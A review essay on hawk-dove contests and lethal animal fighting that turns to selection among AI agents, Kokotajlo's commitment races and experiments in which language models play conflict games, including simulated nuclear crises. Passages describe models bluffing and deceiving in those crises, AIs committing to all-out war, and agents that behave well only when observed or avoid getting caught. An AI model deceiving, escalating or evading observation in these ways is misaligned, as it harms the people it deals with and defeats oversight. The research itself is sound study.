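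Life history therefore explains better than retaliation why some species fight to the death and others do not, since animals in both kinds of species may retaliate. Retaliation still helps explain why an animal with good prospects does not attack every rival. Maynard Smith and Price mentioned both reasons in 1973, so Leimar and McNamara's conclusion mainly changes the emphasis of the original theory.

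Their claim to have essentially resolved the question also goes beyond what the cases they describe can support. Honeybee queens, fig wasps and bowl and doily spiders all attract attention because their fights are dangerous. A fairer test would be to choose species without regard to how they fight, measure what losers could still gain, and then see whether fights are fatal. Species whose losers retreat despite having almost no chance of reproducing later would count against the theory, and studies of lethal fighting are unlikely to find them.

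*Phylogeography of lethal male fighting in a social spider mite* lists low rates of encounter with rival males and differences in relatedness as competing explanations, along with the value of each mating. The founding worms compete for a large prize and also have few rivals, so either or both conditions could explain their readiness to kill.

### How rare are fatal fights?

The spider mite paper states that male fights rarely become lethal, although males fight to the death in several species. Males often avoid fights by displaying, sneaking up to females or mimicking them. *Social competition and selection in males and females* describes more violent contests in polygynous species, in which one male can mate with several females. According to field studies, males in these species often fight until one is defeated, with severe and sometimes fatal wounds. Such fights are particularly common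 where males compete for groups of females during a short breeding season, as many hoofed mammals and seals do.

Mule deer and Arabian oryx are also hoofed mammals. Maynard Smith and Price chose them as striking examples of restraint, not as a sample for estimating how often animals hurt each other.

How dangerous fighting seems also depends on whether one counts deaths per fight or per lifetime. Suppose that each contestant has a 1% chance of being killed in a fight, and that at most one of them dies. A biologist who watches 25 fights has a 60% chance of seeing no deaths, but a male that enters 25 fights during his life has a 22% chance of dying in one of them. Only the lifetime risk measures how strongly selection acts on a male's willingness to fight.

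Grafen explained why field notes may make contests look more peaceful than they are. An animal searching for a vacant territory has to provoke owners into showing themselves, and then it leaves. It may also test several owners before attacking the weakest. If it visits twenty territories and fights seriously only at the last, an observer records nineteen apparent wins for owners and one real fight, but that fight decides whether the animal breeds. Deaths inside a fig or an insect's body are also easy to miss.

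Biologists have probably given species that fight to the death more attention than their numbers deserve, which biases the published record towards lethal fighting. Most encounters between rivals may well end without serious injury, but an animal that fights many times could still face a substantial risk of being killed over its lifetime. To measure that risk, biologists would have to follow the same individuals for years and record how they died, including those that never won a territory or a mate.

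## Does selection among AI agents resemble natural selection in the ways that matter?

An animal that dies in a fight leaves no more offspring, so its way of fighting becomes rarer. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as trading or bargaining with little supervision, do not breed. But developers copy some versions and discard others, which may be enough for selection to act on them.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses a test from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, which holds that natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, whose later members resemble earlier ones, and in which some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions. Even a developer that trains a new model from scratch usually reuses the designs, data and training environments that worked before, so later models resemble earlier ones without being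 copies.

But these conditions are weak enough that web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples, also meet them. To predict whether selection will favour agents that escalate, for instance by breaking off a negotiation or attacking a rival's computers, we need to know what spreads, what counts as success, and who bears the loss when escalation fails.

### Five ways to select an agent

| Process | What spreads | What counts as payoff | Who pays for a failed escalation |
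|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Tendencies within one model | The reward that the developer has programmed | In a simulation, nobody, unless the developer deducts a penalty from the reward |
| Self-play | Tendencies that succeed against copies or earlier versions of the same model | The score against those opponents | The model, through its score, if the game includes a penalty |
| Tournaments between variants | Whole variants, often with small changes | Average score or rank | The losing variant, which the developer drops |
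| Developers' choices | Designs, data and training methods | Test results, revenue and the developer's own judgement | Customers and outsiders, and the developer if they blame it |
| Users' adoption | Running copies of a model | Usefulness, or the appearance of it | The user and whoever the agent was dealing with |

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and an algorithm makes those that earned a high reward more likely. The algorithm usually relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. They consider gradient descent the most obvious selection pressure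 on today's most powerful systems, but think the replacement of deployed systems could become more important.

The processes can also work against each other. Reinforcement learning might make an agent a reckless bargainer, and its developer might reject it after testing. Or the developer might release a cautious agent and find that users prefer a competitor's bolder one. A disposition to escalate becomes common only if it survives every stage.

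### When somebody else bears the loss

In the hawk-dove game, an animal that escalates bears any injury itself. When an AI agent escalates, its *principal*, the person or organisation that deploys it, bears any loss. That loss restrains the agent only if somebody deducts it from the agent's score.

Suppose that the prize is worth 4 and a failed escalation causes a loss of 10, but the score includes only half of that loss. Selection then acts as if the loss were 5, and the stable share of Hawks is 80% instead of 40%. Fights break out in 64% of contests. On average, each agent's score rises by 0.4 per contest, but its principal loses 1.2. If the score includes 4 or less of the loss, every agent becomes a Hawk.

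The developer may not have intended this. A simulation might reward an agent for the terms of its deals but not account for customers who later refuse to do business with its principal.

Destruction also matters less to an agent than death does to an animal. A developer can restore an agent from a saved copy, so losing a fight need not end its future gains. An animal that can expect many more offspring should risk its life only when it is likely to win, but if it could come back to life after losing, any chance of winning would justify the fight.

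However, a developer may withdraw a whole model because of what one copy did. Hammond and colleagues note that software is easy to duplicate, which lets developers spread the expense of training over millions of copies. Suppose a model takes part in a million contests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a scandal that makes the developer withdraw it. The model then has a 63% chance of being withdrawn. A reckless animal does not endanger millions of others like itself in this way. Selection among models could therefore oppose dangerous escalation more strongly than natural selection does, provided people notice the failures and trace them to the right model.

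### Doing well, or doing better than the opponent

In most of the models discussed so far, a strategy spreads when its users do well on average across all their contests. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* instead has agents copy opponents that did better than they did.

A single encounter can have opposite effects under the two rules. Suppose 70% of agents are Hawks, the prize adds 4 to an agent's payoff and an injury subtracts 10. A Hawk meets a Dove and takes the prize, so it gets 4 and the Dove gets 0.

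- If they compare payoffs with each other, the Dove did worse and may become a Hawk.
- If they compare average payoffs across the population, Hawks average −0.9 and Doves 0.6, so the Hawk may become a Dove.

When agents compare themselves only with their opponents, injuries never reduce the number of Hawks. A Hawk suffers injury only in a fight with another Hawk, and if the loser copies the winner, it is still a Hawk. With *p* for the share of Hawks, and copying in proportion to the difference in payoffs, that share grows at the following rates:

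- comparing with the opponent: *p*(1 − *p*)V
- comparing averages: *p*(1 − *p*)(V − *p*C)/2

The first expression does not include the cost of injury, C, so Hawks keep spreading no matter how harmful fights are. In the only stable state, every agent is a Hawk.

More generally, *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* calls a strategy *supreme* if it always earns more than an opponent that uses a different one. A supreme strategy takes over the whole population as long as some agent uses it at the start, and this can happen even if another strategy would earn more against every possible opponent. Bringing similar agents together does not prevent the takeover. Under the usual rule, Hawks suffer when they often meet each other, but here such meetings only delay the conversion of the remaining Doves.

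Selection may also combine the two rules. If one comparison in five is with the opponent and the others are between averages, the stable share of Hawks is 60%. If more than about 43% of comparisons are with the opponent, every agent becomes a Hawk.

A developer that plays two variants against each other and keeps whichever scored higher is therefore using a dangerous rule. A ranking based only on wins and losses has the same defect, because it counts a disastrous defeat the same as a mild one. But comparing payoffs with the opponent isn't harmful in every game. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* also describes a game in which it always leads to the better of two outcomes, whereas another common form of imitation can leave the population in the worse one.

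### Spite among a small number of competitors

In a small population, even selection on average payoffs favours some extra aggression. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition of an ESS to finite populations. He found that a player at such an ESS is "spiteful", because it acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. This effect is stronger in smaller populations. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, a 1979 letter to *Nature*, defines spite more narrowly, as harming oneself in order to harm another more.

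Suppose ten agents, four of them Hawks, each play the hawk-dove game once against every other agent, with the same payoffs as before. Hawks average 1.67 per contest and Doves 1.11, so a Dove that copies whoever scores higher becomes a Hawk. Every agent then averages 0.89. The switch lowers the new Hawk's own payoff by 0.22, so an agent trying only to maximize its own payoff would have stayed a Dove, but it lowers each original Hawk's payoff by 0.78.

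In a small population, each agent is a noticeable share of its competitors' opponents but never plays against itself. Hawks and Doves earn the same when the number of Hawks is V/C times the population, plus one. With V = 4 and C = 10, the extra Hawk hardly matters among 1,000 agents, but it raises the stable share of Hawks from 40% to 50% among ten agents and to 60% among five. If one of three Hawks switches to Dove, it earns nothing while the other two average 0.5 per contest, so Doves cannot spread.

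With only two agents, comparing average payoffs is the same as comparing each agent's payoff with its opponent's. Self-play in games such as Go has this structure, since one side can win only if the other loses. This works for a board game, where losing does no further damage, but it is poor training for a negotiation in which both sides can lose.

In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) applied Schaffer's definition to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries. Players with evolutionarily stable preferences chose war over more of the possible peaceful divisions of a resource than players at a Nash equilibrium did. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reports a similar result for players who decide whether to enter a contest and how hard to try. When players must give something up to enter, they enter more often and put in more effort than at the Nash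 equilibrium.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found Schaffer's effect in a game between commercial language models, the systems behind most current AI agents. In each game, six agents contributed to a shared pool, and if the pool fell short of a target, all six risked losing whatever they had kept. Whether or not the group succeeded, an agent that contributed less than another in the same game could expect to earn more.

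Huynh and colleagues measured what five models earned in different combinations, then calculated which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to the others in its group. In a population of 30, with agents assigned to groups at random, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share, as long as the risk of loss was moderate or high. A population of seven or eight was enough to change which model was favoured. When missing the target carried a 90% risk of loss, the models favoured in the population of six reached it in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random.

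No agents copied each other, and holding back a contribution is not the same as starting a fight. The winners also changed when selection was weak. But the result shows that people who want cooperative agents could end up with selfish ones if they compare too few agents at a time.

Hammond and colleagues asked in 2025 whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than those rewarded for absolute performance, and considered the question largely unanswered. In the hawk-dove game, agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict, and the difference is greatest when an agent has few competitors.

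### Labels, copies and software updates

Computers can record who reserved a resource first, so AI agents could settle contests by ownership and rarely mistake who the owner is. However, each developer may train its agents separately. If one company's agents follow the rule that owners win and another's follow the rule that intruders win, half of the contests between them will become fights. Animals that meet regularly can evolve a common rule, but these agents might first meet when real money is at stake.

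An ESS resists only rare alternatives, but a software update can change many agents at once. If a developer switches more than half of the agents in a market to the opposite ownership rule, the new rule will spread to the rest.

Copies of the same model may also meet often. If winning the prize adds 4 to an agent's payoff and an injury subtracts 10, selection on average payoffs eliminates Hawks when more than about 29% of an agent's meetings are certain to be with its own type. A developer whose model represents both sides in many negotiations therefore has a reason to make that model restrained.

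Users have less reason to want restraint, because each can gain by telling their own agent to hold out for more. Hendrycks expects users to give agents their own goals and constraints. In that case, the users' instructions compete and spread, even if every agent runs on the same model.

Agents that behave well among copies of themselves may also stop doing so when grouped with other agents. In experiments by Huynh and colleagues, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies and one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents with many kinds of partner, including hostile ones.

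Testing could also preserve threats that natural selection would leave to drift, because a developer can stage thousands of attacks during training, so that an agent's response affects its score. The agent will learn to fight back only if enough attackers back down.

The most important difference is probably foresight. Natural selection cannot preserve a mutation for its future usefulness or avoid a bad outcome in advance. A developer can predict that a scoring rule will turn every agent into a Hawk, and replace the rule before this happens. But an agent that can plan may also realise that others yield to a committed opponent, and commit itself before selection has any effect.

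### Wild or domesticated?

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish agents, meaning agents that help themselves spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general and its design to spread. A careful developer cannot prevent this alone, because less careful ones will outcompete it. AI agents could also go through many generations in the time humans take to go through one, which would give selection more opportunities to act.

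Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that intelligent people direct much of this process. Using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents plan and steer more of it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders select for traits they want, such as docility and obedience. In their view, even ruthless market competition might therefore not favour selfish machines.

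Both sides accept that selection can produce dangerous traits. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), in which Boudry restates his case, calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, both in computers and in nature. They disagree about how much people will control the selection.

Boudry and Friederich are right that human choice makes a difference, but breeders do not always want docility. People have bred gamecocks to fight, and a company or an army might also want an agent that wins contests. Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. Hendrycks points out that an AI product can spread because it appears useful, even if it is not. Similarly, an agent that behaves well only when observed could pass as domesticated.

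Hendrycks's argument has a weakness too, because having more options doesn't always help in a conflict. In the game of Chicken, a driver who can still swerve loses to one who has visibly thrown out the steering wheel. An agent known to be unable to pay a ransom is a poor target for extortion, so this constraint may help it compete. Selfishness doesn't necessarily lead to escalation either, since a selfish agent surrounded by Hawks does best by yielding.

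Simulated selection has often favoured cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had language models write strategies for a repeated game, and cooperative strategies won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt when all types started equally common. But cooperation does well in that game because the same players meet many times, so the result may not apply to single encounters between strangers.

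Hendrycks does not regard selfish agents as inevitable and proposes three countermeasures: careful design of agents' motivations, constraints on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation. If careful developers would otherwise lose out, institutions seem the most important, because they could change which agents succeed.

### Racing to commit

Another argument for brinkmanship relies on agents' foresight rather than on selection for aggression. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose every action purely for its expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in without retaliating. It will give in to credible threats unless it has enough to gain from a reputation for resistance. The agent that commits first can therefore control the other, so both have reason to commit as early as possible.

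The order in which the agents learn about each other is what matters. An agent may give way to a commitment it predicts, even before its opponent has made it. By committing quickly, an agent can reduce the risk of learning about such a commitment before making its own, but it then knows less about what it is committing to.

In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs, each wanting only to protect itself, resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so one makes demands it considers reasonable and the other considers bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

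Kokotajlo answers several objections. One is that such intelligent agents would foresee the disaster. He replies that they would all benefit from waiting to learn more, but each could still gain by committing before the others. Another is that people today seldom carry out ruinous threats. He replies that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, making its commitments stronger and more credible than most human ones. He is not certain the problem is serious, but thinks the stakes justify more work on it.

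Selection over many encounters would limit the race. Suppose drivers playing Chicken can either throw out the steering wheel at once, without looking, or look first. As before, a driver gains 1 by winning, loses 1 by giving way and loses 10 in a crash. A driver who looks first gives way to one who has committed, and two drivers who both look first both swerve and get 0. Committing blindly is better only while fewer than 10% of drivers do it. At 10%, 1% of encounters end in a crash.

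This limit depends on agents learning from earlier crashes, or at least on whether they can estimate how many of their opponents have already committed. Kokotajlo worries about very powerful agents that might meet only once, and selection cannot correct a mistake that destroys both sides at their first meeting.

There is no agreed theoretical solution either. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), at first argued that an agent can escape another agent's influence by not simulating that agent before committing. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. The post now claims only that its proposal can prevent slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

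### Commitments that leave a way out

Hammond and colleagues point out that commitments can also be useful. A person cannot promise to forget a secret, but an AI system could be built to erase it, so others might trust the system with more information. The same ability could make threats more effective. For example, a ransomware attacker could extort money more easily if victims were sure that paying would restore their files.

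Some threats are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand control to machines. Hammond and colleagues cite Perimeter, a Soviet system often called Dead Hand, which would guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack had disabled the country's leaders. But once the system had been triggered, there would have been little chance to stop it.

Keeping a human in control helps only if that person is willing and able to intervene. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

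Brinkmanship can also work under human control. With the payoffs in Chicken, a threat works if the chance of a crash is more than about 18%. A supervisor who stopped four out of five threatened attacks would leave a 20% chance of a crash, which is still enough to make the other side yield.

Commitments could instead be less rigid. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide 10 or get nothing. One considers 5 each fair, while the other demands 6 for itself. If neither ever compromises, they always get nothing. But the first agent could accept the demand slightly less than five times in six. The other would then average just under 5, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than half, and only about 17% of negotiations would fail.

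Under this rule, the damage depends on how far apart the two ideas of fairness are. The agent still needs some commitment, because it gets nothing whenever it refuses the remaining 4. Similarly, Hammond and colleagues consider punishment essential to cooperation in many settings but regard vengefulness as a crude way to provide it. They think carefully measured punishments would probably work better.

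Reputation could reduce the need for binding commitments. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that others can find out how it has behaved. An agent could also use this system to build a reputation for carrying out threats, though they expect this to be harder because the agent would have to bear the losses from its threats and escape later punishment.

Agents might also read each other's code before a contest, which animals cannot do. An agent could then follow the rule "toss a coin with anyone who follows this rule, and escalate against everyone else". With a prize of 4, two such agents never fight each other and average 2 each. A Hawk that meets one always has to fight and averages −3. An agent that can choose its rule in advance therefore has a good reason to choose this one.

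However, an agent that follows the rule also averages −3 against a Hawk that cannot change its behaviour. It would do better to make an exception and yield to such opponents. But if agents generally did this, every agent would gain by becoming unable to change its behaviour, and agents would again compete to commit.

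## What do AI agents do when they are placed in such contests?

Researchers have recently had language models play thousands of conflict games against each other and against simple programs. A few of these experiments include selection, so that successful strategies multiply and unsuccessful ones disappear. The others only record how the models behave. The main experiments with selection use the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, which differs from hawk-dove in how a player should respond to aggression.

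### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is a different contest

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The table compares its usual payoffs with those of a hawk-dove game in which the prize is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 10. Defecting and playing Hawk count as aggressive, while cooperating and playing Dove count as peaceful.

| Own move | Prisoner's Dilemma, aggressive opponent | Prisoner's Dilemma, peaceful opponent | Hawk-dove, aggressive opponent | Hawk-dove, peaceful opponent |
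|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 5 | −3 | 4 |
| Peaceful | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the opponent does. Mutual defection is therefore both an equilibrium and an ESS, even though both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they cooperated. In hawk-dove, a player that meets a Hawk loses 3 on average by fighting and nothing by retreating, so mutual aggression is not an equilibrium. The hawk-dove game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma only if injuries are mild. For example, if an injury reduces a player's payoff by 2, two Hawks get 1 each on average, and escalating is better whatever the opponent does.

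Because of this, experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma can show whether agents exploit or punish others, but not whether selection favours a commitment that makes others yield. In Chicken, a driver who has visibly thrown out the steering wheel wins because the other driver does better to swerve. Being visibly certain to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma brings no such advantage, because the other player's best reply is to defect too. Retaliation is also easier to sustain in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Answering a defector with defection raises a player's payoff from 0 to 1, whereas a Retaliator that fights a Hawk does worse than if it had run away.

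When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's earlier defections, and cooperation can last. The experiments with selection use this repeated form.

### Written strategies in a Moran process

Zúñiga Bolívar asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write strategies for the repeated game. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts, then turned them into code. The strategies played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, every move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite, to imitate mistakes.

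The three types then competed in a *Moran process*, a standard model of selection in a small population. At each step, one agent reproduces, and agents with higher payoffs are more likely to do so. Its copy replaces a randomly chosen agent, so the population stays the same size. This repeats until all agents are the same type. If all types earned the same payoff, each type's probability of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

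Zúñiga Bolívar used 12 agents and ran the process 500 times for each combination of model, prompt and starting conditions. With the most direct of the three prompts, aggression took over in the following percentages of runs:

| | 4 of 12 start aggressive | The same, with mistakes | 8 of 12 start aggressive | The same, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
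| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |

Selection clearly worked against aggression when there were no mistakes. The cooperative strategies did well because they behaved more like Retaliators than Doves. The ones GPT-5.4 Mini wrote cooperated with each other on practically every move, but on fewer than 3% of moves against aggressive strategies. They earned a payoff of 3 per round from each other, while aggressive strategies earned about 1.1 from them.

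Mistakes weakened this advantage for every model and prompt. A strategy that punishes defection may also punish an accidental one, and its opponent may then retaliate.

Selection had much less effect on which peaceful type won. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the direct prompt, cooperative and neutral strategies each took over in 49% of runs without mistakes. The two types cooperated with each other on more than 99% of moves, so their payoffs were almost equal and drift largely determined which one took over.

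Many of the aggressive strategies were committed to defecting against every opponent. Those from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated on fewer than one move in ten, even with partners that were ready to cooperate. This commitment failed because opponents defected in return, which is the best reply to constant defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a repeated hawk-dove game, the best reply to a program that always escalates is to yield every time, which would give the program 4 per round. Different payoffs might therefore change the result completely.

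How often aggressive strategies took over also depended on the prompt. When the prompt disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 24% of runs, up from 2%, with equal starting numbers and no mistakes. Another prompt had each model criticise its strategies and rewrite them. With equal starting numbers, this raised the figure from 2% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 4% for GPT-5.4 Mini. When aggressive agents started in the majority, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure from 12% to 59%.

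Since the prompts specified which attitude the models should adopt, the experiment measures how well they write aggressive and cooperative strategies, not which they would choose. No new strategies arise during a run. Zúñiga Bolívar points out that each model coded its own strategies, so a weak result may reflect poor programming. Heადds that a different set of 75 strategies could behave differently. A study by Willis and colleagues used hundreds of agents that learned from each other and found that newer models made outcomes worse. Nobody yet knows whether the two studies disagree because Willis's population was larger or because its form of selection was different.

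### Tournaments in which models multiply

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models choose every move themselves. Their seven tournaments produced almost 32,000 decisions. Six of the tournaments started with 24 agents: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten simple programs. One of the programs was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

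A tournament had five phases, and in each phase every agent played every other. Between phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros divided each type's average score per move by the average over all types, squared the result, and multiplied the number of agents of that type by it. A type that scored 20% above average therefore grew by 44%, before they rounded to whole agents and restored the total to 24.

The researchers told the models how likely a match was to end after each round, and varied this probability. Suppose the opponent cooperates until someone defects against it, and then defects for the rest of the match. If the chance of ending is 10%, always cooperating earns about 29 points on average and always defecting about 14. If the chance is 75%, the match usually ends before the opponent can punish a defection, so always defecting earns 5.3 points on average and always cooperating earns 4.

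Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted to this difference, but GPT-4o mini did not. In the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, both cooperated on more than 85% of moves, and GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. With a 75% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated on 2% of moves and GPT-4o mini on 96%. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 agents. The other eight were copies of a program that begins by defecting and then imitates its opponent. By then nearly every move was a defection, so agents must have earned about 1 point per move, compared with the 3 they could have earned by cooperating with each other.

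Selection favoured aggression when retaliation came too late to matter. Gemini had cooperated readily in longer matches, so this does not show a commitment to aggression. GPT-4o mini came closer to having a fixed disposition, because it kept cooperating when defection would have scored higher.

A model could survive without punishing harshly. In the last tournament, three language models competed with only two kinds of program. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63% of the time after a partner exploited it, compared with 9% for Gemini. Both still gained copies, with Claude going from four to five and Gemini from four to six, while GPT-4o mini fell to three.

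Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so luck could explain small changes in numbers. They describe a 25% chance of ending as a point of balance because no type's numbers changed in that tournament with the more advanced models. But rounding may have hidden weaker selection, since a type with two copies could gain a third only by scoring about 12% above average and lose one only by scoring about 13% below it. Every model received the same prompt, so the tournaments do not test sensitivity to wording. Developers have since replaced all the models.

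### Attack or wait

Experiments without selection can include more recent models and richer situations, but they show only what agents do, not which agents would spread. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a game in which each agent either attacks or does nothing in each period, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The prompt ranked the outcomes, from best to worst, as attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

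In the basic version, two agents played for up to ten periods without knowing how many there would be. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, by adding a third agent, announcing that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting the agents send messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. These percentages of games ended in an attack:

| | Basic game | Third agent | Known end | Messages |
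|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All models | 65 | 81 | 100 | 43 |

Adding a third agent makes an attack more likely even if nobody behaves differently, because one more agent might attack. If each agent attacked independently and as often as in the basic game, the overall chance of an attack would rise from 65% to about 71%. Most of the remaining increase came from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game.

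Announcing which period would be the last had the largest effect. In 60 of the 80 games with a known end, at least one agent attacked in the first period. An agent that expects an attack in the last period has reason to attack one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Several models wrote out this argument when they explained their choices.

Chupilkin concludes that messages helped the agents build trust, but the timing of the attacks casts doubt on this. The entire reduction came in the first period, when attacks fell from 51 games in the basic version to 33 in the version with messages. Agents could not read each other's messages until the following period, so the difference must have come from knowing that they could communicate, or from the changed wording of the prompt. Messages could have prevented few later attacks, since even in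 the basic game only one of the 29 pairs that got through the first period ended in an attack.

For the same reason, the attacks provide little evidence about bluffing. When messages were available, 27 of the 34 games that ended in an attack had only one attacker. In almost all of those 27, the victim could not have read the attacker's promise before the attack, so the promise could not have misled it.

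The payoffs rank the outcomes as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5 justified attacking as a way to avoid the worst outcome, which was being attacked while doing nothing. If Chupilkin had ranked mutual attack last, the game would have been Chicken, and avoiding the worst outcome would have meant doing nothing. The high rates of attack are therefore weak evidence about contests in which a fight is the worst outcome for both sides. As Chupilkin acknowledges, the models' explanations also may not reveal why they acted, because the models generate them like any other text.

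### Chicken and a war of attrition

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, in several games, including Chicken. The players' task in Chicken was to reach an equilibrium in which one drives straight and the other swerves. There are two such equilibria, and nothing in the game indicates who should swerve. Two players that each tossed a coin would succeed only half the time.

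The models struggled to coordinate, even after training and several rounds of messages. Their messages were coherent and generally aimed at an equilibrium, but their actions often did not match what they had said. This need not have involved bluffing, because a player can sincerely say that one of them should swerve without settling which one.

Huh and Mohapatra solved the problem by adding a designer, another copy of the model that could add a statement to one or both players' instructions. After training, the designer's statements were enough to make the players choose opposite actions every time. Such a statement can serve the same purpose as a role asymmetry such as ownership, because it gives the players a common way to decide who yields. With the same statements and two rounds of messages, trained players also coordinated with untrained players and with players from separate training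 runs.

The result does not show that selection would produce such a convention. Training rewarded the players for choosing the action that the equilibrium prescribed, whatever its effect on their own payoff. Selection by payoff would instead favour whichever player got the other to swerve.

The same researchers also tested a war of attrition with a prize of 5. Staying reduced a player's payoff by 2 in the first period, 1 in the second, 0.5 in the third, and so on. These losses never add up to more than 4, so a player that outlasts its rival always gains at least 1. By the fourth period, the loss is only 0.25, so staying is worthwhile if the rival has more than a 5% chance of leaving. In Maynard Smith's game, each further unit of display reduces the payoff by the same amount, so a winner can lose more than the prize is worth.

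Untrained models tended to end the contest early, but in a notable share of cases, especially near the limit of 30 periods, both surrendered at once and neither won anything. Training eliminated these double surrenders, so one player left and the other took the prize. Some of the longest contests may have lasted only because the program treated an unusable answer as a decision to continue. Because losses shrink so quickly, the experiment is also a poor test of whether agents would persist when doing so meant large losses.

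### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne has also studied threats that agents need not carry out. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender through conventional war to a full nuclear attack. Both sides moved at once, and occasionally an accident replaced a model's chosen action with a more dangerous one. Only the affected side knew the change was unintended.

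The models sometimes bluffed by signalling peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and they discussed how the opponent would interpret the signal. This is the clearest evidence of deception in any of these experiments, though the rules required a separate signal and action, which made deception an obvious option.

Threats seldom made the opponent comply and more often provoked counter-escalation. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides were highly credible. No model ever withdrew or accommodated its opponent, although some reduced the level of violence. This resembles a contest between two Hawks, in which commitment brings no advantage because neither side gives way.

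It is harder to judge whether the models were committed to escalating. Every game produced a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. But if a side that withdrew would have lost anyway, it had as little reason to yield as a honeybee queen fighting for the colony. A better test would let the losing side save something of value by withdrawing, and check whether it still fought on.

The results also depended heavily on the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne describes one model as passive in open-ended crises but prepared to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. The number of games is small, but the results suggest that calling a model a Hawk or a Dove makes little sense without describing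 the contest.

### Other models, other numbers, other languages

A model's name does not reliably predict its behaviour either. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including Chicken, and recorded almost 827,000 decisions. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's small models had become much less cooperative since GPT-4o mini, which cooperated 50% of the time. Google's had become more cooperative, rising from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Payne and Alloui-Cros's description of a ruthless Gemini and a trusting OpenAI model therefore does not hold for these later versions.

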